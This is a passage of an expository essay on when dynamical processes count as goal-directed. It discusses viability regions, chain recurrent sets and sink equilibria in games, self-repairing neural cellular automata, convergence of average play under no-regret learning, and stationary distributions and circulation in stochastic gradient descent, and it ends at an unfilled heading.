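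In *Viability Space Decomposition*, McShaffrey and Beer (2026) model organisms that die when they reach the boundary of their viable region while moving outward. They distinguish between starting states from which an organism never dies and those from which its survival is robust. Survival is robust only if all sufficiently close starting states lead to the same attractor inside the boundary.

Suppose that an organism moving on the nested orbits dies when x goes beyond −1 or 1. If undisturbed, it survives indefinitely from any r below 1. But three pushes of 0.3 away from the centre take it from r = 0.2 to 0.5, then to 0.8, and then to 1.1, where it dies within one turn. The first two pushes alone would not kill it, but the motion does not undo them, so the third is fatal. No starting state with r below 1 is robust by McShaffrey and Beer's definition, because the region contains no attractor.

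An attractor inside the boundary doesn't guarantee survival either. Suppose the same point also spirals inward, with r′ = −0.1r. If it starts on the y-axis at a distance of 1.2 from the centre, |x| reaches about 1.03 during the first quarter-turn, so the point crosses the boundary and dies. Without the boundary it would have continued to the centre, so a criterion based only on where paths end would miss this death.

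Aubin also links these regions to Lyapunov functions. He uses largest viable and invariant sets to determine whether, for a given quantity c, there is a smallest Lyapunov function that is nowhere below c. In the simplest case, the process follows a single rule and the function is only required never to increase. The smallest function then gives each state the highest value that c will take from that state onward. Franks uses the same construction in proving Conley's theorem.

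Suppose that c measures how close an organism is to its limits and equals 1 at the boundary. The states where Aubin's function is at most 1 are exactly those from which the organism never crosses the boundary. Staying within a region is thus a Lyapunov criterion that requires the function never to rise, instead of requiring it to fall. Nested orbits fail the original criterion but meet this one, since r never rises on them.

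### Chain recurrent sets as the outcome of a game

Christos Papadimitriou and Georgios Piliouras proposed a similar weakening in game theory. Because learning often fails to reach an equilibrium, they suggested that the outcome of a game is a chain recurrent set. The definition of this set allows small jumps, which Biggar and colleagues compare to rounding errors that someone could choose. By Conley's theorem, every path approaches a single connected piece of the chain recurrent set. *Swim till You Sink* (2024) describes the wider programme as an effort to make the long-run behaviour of natural learning rules the "meaning of the game".

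*The Replicator Dynamic, Chain Components and the Response Graph* (2022) sets three conditions for a good solution concept. Play from almost all starting points should converge to the solution and stay there, every game should have a solution, and a computer should be able to find it efficiently. The paper notes that the set of all strategies meets these conditions but isn't enlightening.

The more informative pieces are the sink chain components, which small jumps can lead into but not out of. In general, chain recurrent pieces can be infinitely numerous and arbitrarily complicated, but in games there is a simpler way to look for them. It uses a graph whose nodes are the combinations of one action per player. An arrow runs from one combination to another if a single player can make the change without lowering their own payoff. A sink equilibrium is a group of combinations in which each can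 be reached from every other by following arrows, and which no arrow leaves. Adding probabilities to the arrows gives a random walk on the group, called a Markov–Conley chain. *Swim till You Sink* reports a result by Biggar and Shames that, under the replicator dynamics, each sink chain component contains at least one sink equilibrium.

For example, when two drivers each choose a side of the road, "both left" and "both right" are separate sink equilibria. Each contains only one combination of choices, so the concept gives a precise prediction once we know the drivers' starting choices.

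Matching Pennies with the option to forfeit has nine combinations. Arrows lead away from forfeits but never toward them, since forfeiting always gives a player a lower payoff. The only sink equilibrium therefore consists of the four combinations of heads and tails. *The Attractor of the Replicator Dynamic in Zero-Sum Games* (2023) proves that every zero-sum game has exactly one sink chain component, which consists of the strategies that mix only combinations from the sink equilibrium. In this game, that component is the square of strategies in which nobody forfeits, and it is also the set that attracts play under the replicator dynamics.

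Without the option to forfeit, the sink chain component is the whole game, so there are no outside states for it to attract. When both players show heads, the second gains by switching to tails, then the first gains by switching, then the second again, and then the first. The arrows therefore connect all four combinations in a ring. *The Attractor of the Replicator Dynamic in Zero-Sum Games* shows that the sink chain component is the whole game in every zero-sum game with a fully mixed, or interior, equilibrium.

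The Markov–Conley chain gives slightly more information about Matching Pennies than the set does. A walk that follows an arrow at every step spends a quarter of its time at each combination. If a match on heads won 3 instead of 1, both players would show heads a third of the time in equilibrium. The walk would stay the same, because the arrows show only which changes raise a player's payoff, not by how much.

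The sink chain component can cover the whole game even when almost every path converges to only part of it. Suppose the first player in Matching Pennies may also show a token, which wins 0.5 against heads and loses 2 against tails. Heads always scores at least 0.5 more than the token, so under the replicator dynamics the token's probability goes to zero from every starting point where heads has positive probability.

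Yet the token beats tails when the second player shows heads, so an arrow leads to the token, and other arrows lead back. All six combinations belong to the sink equilibrium, and the sink chain component again covers the whole game. The component includes the token because an arbitrarily small jump can set the probability of heads to exactly zero, and the token can then replace tails. A set defined to allow such jumps can therefore be much larger than the set that most paths approach.

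Small changes to the rule can also greatly change the chain recurrent set, and *Nash, Conley, and Computation* concludes that this set is too brittle for analysing games in general. For example, every state on a disc of nested orbits is chain recurrent when r′ = 0, but only the centre is when r′ = −0.001r. The drift of multiplicative weights in Matching Pennies is another example.

The paper favours Morse decompositions, which divide the long-run behaviour into finitely many invariant sets. All other paths run from one set to another in a fixed order. Such a coarse description can remain valid when the rule changes slightly. But it can also be uninformative, since treating the whole space as one set is a valid decomposition.

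### A self-repairing pattern that keeps moving

A process can keep moving inside a region that is independently specified and attracting. *Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance* (Masumori, Sato and Ikegami, 2026) studied this in growing neural cellular automata. These are grids in which each cell repeatedly updates its values from its own state and its neighbours', using a small neural network shared by all the cells. The researchers trained the network to grow a picture of a lizard from a single cell and to regrow it after damage.

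Each cell holds 16 numbers. Training compared four of them, for colour and transparency, with the target picture and left the other 12 (the hidden values) free. The training target was therefore the set of all states that show the lizard, whatever their hidden values. The researchers trained eight models from different random seeds at each of several update rates. The update rate is the probability that a cell updates at any step. The finished lizard had about 500 living cells on a grid of 72 by 72.

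After the picture had settled, the cells' internal values kept changing. They fluctuated even when every cell updated at every step, so randomly skipped updates could not be the cause. To see whether the motion repeated, Masumori and colleagues compared the system's states at all pairs of times and marked the closest tenth of the pairs. This method marks a tenth of the pairs in any data, so only the arrangement of the marks can show repetition. The marks formed diagonal lines, which appear when a process retraces a stretch of its earlier path. When every cell updated at every step, the lines formed regular bands, a sign of strongly periodic motion.

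Masumori and colleagues call this an attracting recurrent state. Their evidence that it is attracting comes from damage tests. Every 500 steps, they set all 16 numbers to zero within five pixels of a chosen point. Each time, the state jumped far from its usual region and then moved back over hundreds of steps. Cells far from the damage also departed from their usual values, some after a delay.

This is much better evidence of persistence than an undisturbed run that stays in bounds. But the return appears in a two-dimensional map based on one average per cell, which can distort distances and hide differences among the 16 numbers. The researchers call the evidence for attracting recurrent dynamics suggestive and recommend measuring whether nearby paths converge or separate.

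They also tested whether the small fluctuations help with repair. Outside a circle around the damage, they blocked every update whose average size was 0.01 or less. They varied the circle's radius from 3 to 20 pixels and ran 30 trials per model. Repair was significantly worse for radii up to 13 pixels but not at 14, when the circle contained about 74 per cent of the living cells.

The exact boundary is uncertain. The comparison used only seven models, because the eighth failed to recover from this damage even without interference, and such a small sample could miss a moderate effect at 14 pixels. Blocking small updates also blocks any small corrections that repair requires, so the test does not isolate the effect of the fluctuations. It does show that repair depends on small updates well outside the damaged area.

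When cells updated with a probability of 0.3 or less, the internal state drifted instead of following a compact, repeating path. If one of these models keeps showing the lizard, the region of states that show it is a better candidate for the goal than any path within that region.

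## Average behaviour as a weaker criterion

The average state of a process may converge even if the state itself never does. In the continuous xy game, for example, the players' average position approaches the game's equilibrium at the origin, but their actual position does not. If a criterion for goal-directedness can use the average instead of the state, the equilibrium counts as the game's goal.

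### The average of an orbit

Suppose a point circles the origin at a distance r and a speed of one radian per unit of time. Its average position over a time T is the integral of its position divided by T. Over each full turn the integral is zero, so only the last, incomplete turn contributes. The length of that contribution is at most 2r, which it reaches after half a turn, so the average lies within 2r/T of the origin. If r = 1, the average is within 0.002 of the origin after 1,000 units of time.

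The average approaches the origin from every starting point, even after a push. If a push moves the point from r = 1 to r = 1.2, the positions before the push contribute at most 2 to the total and those after it at most 2.4, so the average lies within 4.4/T of the origin. The average therefore shows plasticity and persistence, although the point itself stays on the larger circle.

### Regret and average play

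A similar result holds for all two-player zero-sum games if both players keep their regret low. A player's regret after T rounds is the total payoff its best fixed strategy would have earned against the opponent's actual play, minus the total the player earned. A method has no regret if this difference grows more slowly than T, so that average regret per round goes to zero.

Let u(x, y) be the first player's payoff when it plays x and the opponent plays y. The second player then receives −u(x, y). Let x̄ and ȳ be the players' average strategies over T rounds, and U the first player's total payoff. Since payoffs are linear in the probabilities, playing x in every round would have earned the first player T·u(x, ȳ). The two regrets are therefore

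R₁ = T·maxₓ u(x, ȳ) − U, R₂ = U − T·min_y u(x̄, y)

When we add them, U cancels:

(R₁ + R₂)/T = maxₓ u(x, ȳ) − min_y u(x̄, y)

The right-hand side is the equilibrium gap, the total that the players could gain if each in turn switched from its average strategy while the other kept its own. As both average regrets go to zero, the gap does too, and average play approaches equilibrium. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) proves the same identity for zero-sum networks of players.

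This derivation does not require play to settle. Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that a player who follows the regularized leader in continuous time has an average regret of at most a constant divided by the elapsed time T, whatever the opponent does. In Matching Pennies under the replicator dynamics, the convergence of the averages can also be shown directly. Let p and q be the first and second players' probabilities of heads. The first player's log odds of heads change at the rate 2(2q − 1), and on the orbit from p = 0.5 and q = 0.9 they never move more than about 2.2 from their starting value. The average of q up to time T therefore lies within about 0.55/T of one half. *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization* (2014) likewise attributes the convergence to the paths staying away from the boundary.

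Meanwhile, the players' current strategies remain far from equilibrium. Their equilibrium gap never falls below 0.8 on this orbit, so at every moment at least one player could gain a good deal by switching. Dynamic regret detects this because it compares a player with the best choice at each moment instead of the best fixed strategy. As *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) notes, the players' combined dynamic regret equals the sum of these gaps over time. In Matching Pennies it therefore grows by at least 0.8 per unit of time, while ordinary regret stays bounded.

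### Shapley's game

Outside zero-sum games, the players' payoffs no longer cancel, and vanishing regret guarantees less. The guarantee concerns how often the players make each combination of choices. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over these combinations under which neither player would gain by always playing the same action while the other's behaviour stayed unchanged. Ostrovski and van Strien (2013) explain in *Payoff Performance of Fictitious Play* that, under no-regret play, these frequencies approach the set of such equilibria, but not necessarily any single one.

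The set of coarse correlated equilibria can be large and can include very poor play. Mertikopoulos and colleagues cite a proof that such an equilibrium may use only strictly dominated actions, which earn less than some alternative whatever the opponent does.

In fictitious play, one of the oldest models of learning in games, each player chooses the best response to the frequencies of the opponent's past actions. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) recounts its history. In 1951 Julia Robinson proved that in two-player zero-sum games, the players' average payoffs converge to the value of the game. In 1964 Lloyd Shapley found a game with three actions per player in which fictitious play never converges to an equilibrium.

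*On the convergence of fictitious play algorithm in repeated games* (2024) gives a simple version of Shapley's game. Each player picks 1, 2 or 3. The first player earns 1 if the numbers match, and the second earns 1 if its number comes right after the first player's, with 1 following 3. All other payoffs are zero. In the only equilibrium, both players choose each number a third of the time and earn 1/3 on average.

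If both players have mostly been choosing 1, the second does better by switching to 2, and the first eventually follows. Play cycles through six combinations: (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 2), (2, 3), (3, 3) and (3, 1). A player switches only when the opponent's new choice outweighs its earlier ones, which takes longer as the history grows. In the long run, each combination lasts about 1.47 times as long as the one before, so each full cycle takes about ten times as long as the last. The averages therefore cycle too, and the proportion of time a player has spent on any one number keeps swinging between about 13 and 59 per cent.

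Both players' average regrets still vanish, as Ostrovski and van Strien prove for continuous fictitious play in every two-player game. Both players also earn more than at equilibrium. In each of the six combinations, one player earns 1 and the other earns 0, so together they earn 1 per round instead of 2/3, and each player's average swings between about 0.41 and 0.59. If the players' goal is a high payoff, failing to reach equilibrium does not harm them.

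The cycle doesn't attract every starting point, and *On the Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2022) explains why certain symmetric starts lead to equilibrium instead. Cycling also occurs outside fictitious play. In *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026) prove that a cycle of this kind is stable under continuous fictitious play exactly when it is stable under the replicator dynamics. They also explain why Matching Pennies is a special case. Average play converges to equilibrium when fictitious play follows a stable cycle of four combinations, but not when it follows a longer cycle in a game with an interior equilibrium.

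The averages in Shapley's game follow a loop called the Shapley polygon. Biggar and Papadimitriou describe a proposal to treat the time average of this polygon as the predicted outcome of such games. In the symmetric version above, if we average the averages with a weight of 1/t at time t, every stretch of the cycle counts equally and the result converges to one third for each number. But if investigators may average again whenever the first average fails to settle, they can find a stable average in many more processes.

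### A running average as part of the state

We can also add the average to the state. If z is the original state and m its average up to time t, then tm is the integral of z. Differentiating gives m + tm′ = z, so

m′ = (z − m)/t

In the enlarged process, z keeps circling while m converges to the origin. The process now has a component, m, that behaves as the attractor account requires, though it recovers from disturbances more and more slowly. If someone adds 0.5 to m at time 100, the error is still 0.25 at time 200 and 0.05 at time 1,000.

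An exponential moving average, which follows m′ = a(z − m) for some constant a, discounts old states at a constant rate and so recovers equally fast at any time. *The Unusual Effectiveness of Averaging in GAN Training* (Yazıcı, Foo and colleagues, 2018) shows that in the xy game this average never settles but circles the origin on a smaller orbit than z. With a = 0.001, its orbit has about a thousandth of the radius of z's. Whether the enlarged process has a component that converges to a point therefore depends on the averaging method, although z moves in the same way under both methods.

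Adding the running average m to the state doesn't show that the original process had a goal. We could add a variable w with w′ = −w to any process, and w would converge to 0, but nobody would conclude that the original process was pursuing w = 0. The running average is more informative than w because its limit depends on how z moves, so an orbit around another centre would give a different limit. But m only measures the average of z, and its convergence doesn't show that anything is regulating that average.

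### Averages that fail

The result depends on which quantity we average. On the nested circles, the average position is the same for every orbit, but the average squared distance from the origin is r². After a push from r = 1 to r = 1.2, the average squared distance approaches 1.44 and never returns to 1. Someone who claims that the process aims at the origin therefore needs a reason to average position rather than squared distance.

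Even the average position can fail to converge to the equilibrium if the game changes over time. Suppose that x′ = −αy and y′ = αx, where α switches between 1 and −1 every π units of time. The origin is always an equilibrium, but the players move halfway round a circle of radius r and then back. Their average position approaches a point about 0.64r from the origin, in a direction that depends on where they started. In *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games*, Fiez, Sim and colleagues (2021) prove that play remains recurrent when a zero-sum game changes periodically around a fixed equilibrium, and they construct such games in which the average strategies do not converge to that equilibrium. In their two-player games with finitely many actions, the average payoffs do converge to the average value of the game over a period.

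Whether the average converges also depends on the update rule. When both players in the xy game take simultaneous steps of constant size, their distance from the origin grows exponentially. Their average position then diverges too, because the number of steps it is divided by grows only linearly. With a starting distance of 1 and a step size of 0.1, the average position is about 1.45 from the origin after 1,000 steps and about 105 after 2,000.

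If the players take turns, their positions stay bounded and the averages converge. Each step changes x by −ηy, where η is the step size, so the sum of the values of y is the total change in x divided by −η. Because x stays bounded, so does this sum, and the average of y over T steps shrinks in proportion to 1/T. Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019) show in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* that a player who takes turns has bounded regret against any fixed strategy, however the opponent moves. They also mention that simultaneous gradient steps of constant size have regret that grows only as √T in small zero-sum games with bounded choices. In such games, the current strategies can move away from the equilibrium while their average moves toward it.

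The average of good states can also be a bad state. If a driver passes a tree on the left half the time and on the right the other half, the average path runs into the tree. Averaging the weights of a network can fail in the same way. With the loss (ab − 1)²/2, the weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both give a loss of zero, but their average, (0, 0), gives a loss of 1/2. Averaging the two networks' outputs would give the correct result, because both outputs are 1. The theorem about regret applies to averages of strategies, in which payoffs are linear, and not to averages of weights.

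### Regulated averages and aimless ones

Averages seem better suited to biology, where many regulated quantities oscillate. Thorsen, Agafonov and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Concentration and Frequency Control in Oscillatory Homeostats*, study chemical feedback systems that keep the average concentration of a substance at a set level. In the simplest of their examples, x is the concentration of the regulated substance and e that of a controller that removes it. In suitable units,

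x′ = k − e, e′ = x − s

where k is the rate at which x flows in and s is the set level. The average of x − s over time T is the change in e divided by T. As long as e stays within bounds, the average of x must therefore approach s.

The average of x approaches s after a permanent change as well as after a single push. If the inflow k rises permanently from 1 to 3, the average of x still approaches s, while the average of e rises from 1 to 3. Thorsen and colleagues also describe systems with an attracting cycle in which x peaks at more than ten times its set level but still averages that level. Their examples of the weaker, conservative kind include the Lotka–Volterra equations, in which the average number of predators is the same on every loop, as is the average number of prey.

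The same equations can also describe a weight bouncing on a frictionless spring. Let e be the weight's position, x its velocity and k a constant outside force, and set s to zero. The average velocity approaches zero over time, even if the force triples, because the weight's position stays bounded. The same is true of a fly in a sealed jar, however it flies. The average rate of change of any bounded quantity approaches zero, so a criterion based on stable averages admits many aimless processes.

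A cell's feedback system may still differ from the weight, but something other than the average has to distinguish them. For example, if another part of the cell responded to its total exposure to x over several hours, the average concentration would affect what the cell did next.

### When something uses the average

This suggests a stricter version of the proposal, in which an average counts as a goal only when something uses it. In the simplest case, an algorithm outputs the average. Yazıcı and colleagues did this when training image generators against detectors. They kept a running average of each generator's weights but didn't use it in training. On several image collections, the averaged generators scored better on standard measures of image quality than the unaveraged ones.

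The theory for zero-sum games doesn't cover such networks, so it doesn't guarantee these results. The exponential average was usually more reliable than the uniform average, which could make the images worse when it covered too much of the training run. Yazıcı and colleagues therefore started the uniform average late. In a small test on artificial data, the exponential average also improved three methods designed to prevent cycling, which they take as a sign that those methods may still cycle.

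If producing good images is a goal here, it belongs to the whole procedure, including the averaging step, and not to the training contest alone. Deleting the stored average would change the final images without changing the contest.

In fictitious play, by contrast, players choose their actions based on the average of past play. *Learning in nonatomic games, Part I* (2021) contrasts such methods with the family that includes the replicator dynamics, which depend on the players' current state. If we changed the stored frequencies in fictitious play, the players might choose different actions in the next round. The averages are therefore part of the process's state, and we can apply the original criterion to them.

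In zero-sum games, the players' average strategies meet this criterion. Ostrovski and van Strien show that, under continuous fictitious play, t times a player's best available payoff against the opponent's average strategy changes at a rate equal to the player's current payoff. In a zero-sum game the two players' current payoffs cancel, so t times the equilibrium gap of the average strategies stays constant. The gap therefore falls in proportion to 1/t, even while the players keep switching actions. It is zero only at equilibrium, and one can calculate it from the payoffs without knowing where play will end up. The process thus has a falling quantity that someone could specify in advance, though recovery slows as the history grows, as it does for any running average.

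Cai and colleagues go further and have each player run an ordinary learning algorithm internally but play the average of all the strategies it has produced so far. The algorithm needs as input what each action would have earned against the opponents' latest internal strategies, which nobody has played. Because payoffs are linear, the player can calculate this from what the action earns against the opponents' averages. Suppose an action earns 0.5 against those averages in round 3, and the player has already calculated values of 0.2 and 0.6 for the first two rounds. The three values must average 0.5, so they add up to 1.5 and the latest is 0.7.

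This changes what the players actually do. Their internal strategies may keep cycling, but the strategies they play approach equilibrium, so an opponent who sees a player's current strategy can gain less and less from it. With optimistic multiplicative weights as the internal algorithm, the equilibrium gap shrinks in proportion to 1/T. The method requires linear payoffs, and the players must recover the missing values correctly, which is possible only if they all follow the same procedure.

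Cai and colleagues also require the guarantee to hold in every round. Without that condition, an algorithm could cycle for 999 rounds, play the average in round 1,000 and count as having converged.

Players' average strategies can approach equilibrium much faster than their current strategies. When players learn only the payoff of the action they took, the error of the averages after T rounds can shrink at a rate of T^(−1/2). *The Harder Path* (2026) proves that the root-mean-square error of the current strategies can't in general shrink faster than T^(−1/4). Ignoring constants, reducing the error to 0.01 takes 10,000 rounds at the first rate and 100 million at the second. This is because in some games, as one player approaches equilibrium, the other's actions earn nearly equal payoffs, which makes it hard to learn which action is better. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum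 Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* shows that current strategies can also converge at T^(−1/2) if the players see each other's actions.

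## Noisy training and circulating steady states

Most training runs are noisy because each step uses only a small random batch of examples. At a minimum of the loss, the gradient over all the data is zero, but the gradient over a batch usually isn't, so the next step moves the parameters away and the run never comes to rest. However, the probability of finding the run in each part of the state space can settle. A probability distribution that the process leaves unchanged is called a stationary distribution, and approaching one is another sense in which a process might tend toward something.

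### Settling as a distribution

Suppose each step multiplies x by 0.9 and then adds a random number with mean 0 and variance 1. If x has variance v before a step, it has variance 0.81v + 1 afterwards, so the variance settles at about 5.3. If x starts at 100, its average falls to about 0.5 within 50 steps. After that, x still jumps by about 1 at each step, but its distribution barely changes. If someone pushes x back to 100, it returns to the same distribution.

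No useful function of x can fall at every step, because a kick can always raise it. A weaker condition requires only the function's expected value to fall. Let V = x². Its expected value after one step is 0.81x² + 1, which is lower than x² when x is more than about 2.3 from zero. Outside the interval from −3 to 3, V falls by at least 0.71 per step on average.

This is an example of a Foster–Lyapunov condition, named after a theorem Gordon Foster published in 1953. It requires a nonnegative function V whose expected value falls by at least a fixed amount ε per step outside a bounded set. Inside the set, V may rise, as long as its expected value stays finite. The average time to return to the set is then at most V/ε steps. From x = 10, the bound is 141 steps, although the process usually takes about a dozen.

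Foster's theorem covers processes that have a countable number of states and can get from any state to any other. Such a process has a stationary distribution exactly when some V meets the condition for a finite set of states. In continuous state spaces, similar theorems need further assumptions about the noise. Whenever a stationary distribution exists, the expected number of steps until the process returns to the set can serve as V, because it falls on average by exactly 1 per step outside the set. Like Massera's integral, this V is calculated from the process's own future behavior, so its existence shows only that the process settles.

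Foster developed the theorem for queues. Suppose that each minute there is a 30 per cent chance that someone joins a queue and a 50 per cent chance that someone leaves it, if anyone is there. The queue shrinks by 0.2 people a minute on average until it is empty. If a coach brings 20 people, the queue takes 100 minutes on average to clear, and in the long run it is empty 40 per cent of the time. The queue recovers from every such disturbance, but few people would say that it aims to be short.

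### Descent and circulation

A stationary distribution describes where a process spends its time but not how it moves. To separate the two, let b be the drift, the average velocity at each state, and let the noise add kicks with covariance 2D per unit of time. The matrix D specifies how strong the kicks are in each direction. If many copies of the process run at once with density p, the drift carries them along while the noise spreads them from crowded regions into emptier ones. When D is constant, the net flow of copies is

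J = bp − D∇p

The density stays the same when as many copies enter each small region as leave it, which means the divergence of J is zero. This happens either when J is zero everywhere, which physicists call detailed balance, or when J circulates, so that copies keep moving without piling up anywhere.

Now suppose that the drift has the form

b = −(D + Q)∇U

where U is a function of the state and Q is a constant antisymmetric matrix, meaning that its entries satisfy Qᵢⱼ = −Qⱼᵢ. Try the density p = exp(−U), scaled so that the total probability is 1. Its gradient is −p∇U, so the spreading due to the noise cancels the part of the drift that contains D. This leaves

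J = −pQ∇U = Q∇p

The divergence of Q∇p is a sum of second derivatives of p, each multiplied by an entry of Q. The order of differentiation doesn't matter, but Qᵢⱼ and Qⱼᵢ have opposite signs, so the terms cancel in pairs, and so the density exp(−U) is stationary.

If we switch off the noise but keep the drift, U changes at the rate

∇U · b = −∇U · D∇U

The Q term disappears because ∇U · Q∇U is zero for any antisymmetric Q. U's rate of change is never positive, so U never rises along the noise-free drift. The D part of the drift moves the state down U, and the Q part moves it along U's contours. Zhu and colleagues' division of motion into friction-like and magnetism-like parts has the same form.

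For example, let a point in the plane feel an inward pull of strength a while it rotates at speed w, with independent kicks of variance 2D per unit of time in each coordinate:

x′ = −ax − wy + noise, y′ = wx − ay + noise

Here U = a(x² + y²)/(2D), and each coordinate has a stationary variance of D/a, whatever w is. With a = 0.1 and D = 0.01, the variance is 0.1 whether the point doesn't rotate or circles once every 1.26 units of time. The noise makes U rise on average near the centre, but beyond a squared distance of 2D/a the pull makes U fall on average, as a Foster–Lyapunov condition requires.

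At a = 0, only the rotation remains, as in the continuous xy game. Each kick moves the point to a new circle and nothing brings it back, so the expected squared distance from the centre grows by 4D per unit of time. With D = 0.01, it rises from 1 to 5 in 100 units. Without noise, every circle has a stationary distribution, with the probability spread evenly around it. Once there is any noise, no stationary distribution exists in the unbounded plane.

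An attracting cycle withstands the same noise. If r′ = r(1 − r²) and the point rotates at constant speed, the stationary density is proportional to exp(−V/D), where V = (1 − r²)²/4 is the Lyapunov function used earlier for this cycle. With D = 0.01, r stays near 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.07. The cycle doesn't correct shifts in timing, so they add up to a spread of about a radian after about 50 units of time. Noise therefore acts like a long series of small disturbances, which accumulate in the directions that the process doesn't correct.

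### Circulation in stochastic gradient descent

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is gradient descent on small random batches of data. In the late 2010s, researchers asked whether its noise only scatters training around a minimum of the loss or also makes it circulate. Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, argued that it circulates. They modelled SGD as a drift down the loss plus noise, assumed that this process has a unique stationary distribution, and defined a potential Φ that is lowest where the distribution is densest. They proved that Φ equals the loss only if the noise is equally strong in all directions.

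In small networks that classified images, the noise differed greatly between directions. The rank of its covariance matrix was only 0.3 to 2 per cent of the number of weights, so nearly all the noise lay in a small fraction of the possible directions. This pattern barely changed over the last 80 per cent of training.

Whether noise makes training circulate depends on how the directions of the noise line up with those of the curvature. Chaudhari and Soatto's inference that unequal noise adds a circulating force is therefore too strong. On the loss (x² + 3y²)/2 with independent random kicks to x and y, each coordinate settles separately and nothing circulates, however unequal the kicks are. If the kicks instead tend to push x and y in the same direction, the process moves out along the diagonal, but y shrinks three times as fast as x, so on average the process returns by a different route and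 traces clockwise loops.

To look for loops, Chaudhari and Soatto trained a small network on shrunken images of handwritten digits for 100,000 epochs (passes through the data), recorded the weights after each epoch, and discarded the first 1,000. The changes in the weights contained slow periodic components, and the weights remained correlated with their earlier values over long spans. The long correlations rule out independent random steps, but a noisy process without circulation can stay correlated for a long time where the loss is nearly flat. The periodic components are better evidence of loops, though they formed broad bumps in the spectrum instead of the sharp peaks of a regular cycle.

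The term "limit cycles" in the paper's title can also be misleading. In the theory, the circulating force moves the weights along contours of the potential, so if it acted alone, the weights would follow nested orbits rather than an attracting cycle.

In *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD*, Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2021) also questioned the closed loops. They expected real networks, where the curvature takes many different values, to have many oscillations with unrelated frequencies. Together, these oscillations produce a path that never repeats and gradually fills a surface.

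They resumed training five image classifiers whose performance had levelled off and tracked the weights for ten more epochs. The weights moved nearly the same distance in each step and kept getting farther from where they started. This growth doesn't show whether the weights would ever settle into a stationary distribution. In a bowl-shaped loss with a pull of strength a, the distance from the start levels off only after a time of about 1/a, so in very flat directions ten epochs may be much too short to see this. Where the loss is completely flat, there is no pull and the spread never stops growing.

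To explain the motion, Kunin and colleagues treated the weights and their velocity as the position and velocity of a particle that slides in a bowl with friction and random kicks. They assumed that the noise in each direction is proportional to the curvature in that direction, as the pull toward the bottom is. Since the variance in a direction is the strength of the noise divided by the strength of the pull, the curvature should cancel and the weights should spread equally in all curved directions. The function that governs where the weights go would then be a round bowl, even if the loss were a long, narrow valley.

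Kunin and colleagues tested their theory on a ResNet-18 network, in a plane where the loss was about six times as curved in one direction as in the other. The weights spread about equally in both directions. The theory also predicts how the distance per step depends on the step size, batch size and momentum. After one measurement to fix an unknown constant, these predictions closely matched runs with other settings. This function is better than a potential inferred from the run itself, because they derived its shape from the curvature and the update rule.

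In a plot of position against velocity along a single direction, the path looked like a noisy rotation. A mass on a spring jostled by air molecules also rotates in such a plot, because it moves fastest through the middle and stops at the ends. The rotation is evidence of momentum, and it can occur without the model's weights traveling around loops.

### Loss that levels off while the weights move

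Larger networks don't come to rest either. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points*, trained a 101-layer image classifier for 90 epochs and divided the step size by ten every 30 epochs. Within each stage the loss levelled off, but the gradient over the data stayed roughly as large as before. Among runs with a constant step size, those with smaller steps had larger gradients. One such run, continued to 300 epochs, showed no clear change after about epoch 50. A language model behaved similarly. On a smaller image collection that the network could fit completely, however, the gradient went to zero.

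Zhang and colleagues explain this with invariant measures, which extend the idea of stationary distributions to processes without noise. For many standard networks, they prove that the change in the loss per step, averaged over the run, approaches zero. Most of the proof is devoted to showing that the weights stay bounded. Once the loss is bounded, its total change is limited, so its average change per step must approach zero as the run gets longer. The theorem therefore applies whether a run stays at a minimum, cycles or wanders. They acknowledge that it doesn't determine how low the loss ends up.

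Even the average loss is not guaranteed to converge. Zhang and colleagues cite Jean-Christophe Yoccoz's example of a continuous rule on a compact space where the average of a smooth quantity never converges. Whether gradient descent can behave this way is an open problem.

Even when long-term averages settle, they may depend on where training started. *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* (2022) argues that the weights can't generally be expected to have a single stationary distribution, so two runs may have different long-term averages. It proposes studying the function that the network computes instead, because different weights can give the same function. Two runs might then learn the same function even if their weights never visit the same region. Under this approach, plasticity would require only that runs reach the same behaviour, rather than the same states.

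Deliberately adding noise can remove the dependence on the starting point. *Is Stochastic Gradient Descent Effective?* (2025) proves that a continuous model of SGD has at least one stationary distribution. If every step also includes a little Gaussian noise, so that there is noise in every direction, the stationary distribution is unique and the process converges to it. The flow J need not vanish there, so the proof doesn't rule out circulation.

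The results are clearest when the noise is equally strong in all directions. *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* (2025) simulated 2 million steps with this kind of noise, using a model whose loss doesn't change when all the weights are multiplied by a constant. For step sizes from 0.001 to 0.1, the average loss and the entropy (a measure of how widely the weights spread) closely matched the theoretical predictions for the stationary distribution.

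Real SGD noise is different, and recent work mostly treats circulation as a likely consequence. According to *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026), unequal noise and flat directions in the loss can produce circular currents around critical points, and SGD can get stuck along a flat direction. *Self-organized learning emerges from coherent coupling of critical neurons* (2025) divides the force that drives training into the slope of a landscape, a rotating flow and a term for noise that varies with the weights. It argues that the rotating flow tends to destabilise local attractors, which helps training move between them. The review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) says that currents can persist after the loss has stabilised.

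One way to detect circulation is to check whether a recording of the process would look different played backwards. *Thermodynamic Irreversibility of Training Algorithms* (2026) uses the standard measure of this, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of a step and the probability of its reverse. For the rotating point with inward pull a and rotation speed w, this measure averages 2w²/a per unit of time. It is zero without rotation and rises with w, although the stationary distribution doesn't change. A positive value is evidence of a direction in time but not of a goal, since faster rotation doesn't make the point better at returning to the centre.

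### Surprise as a substitute for value

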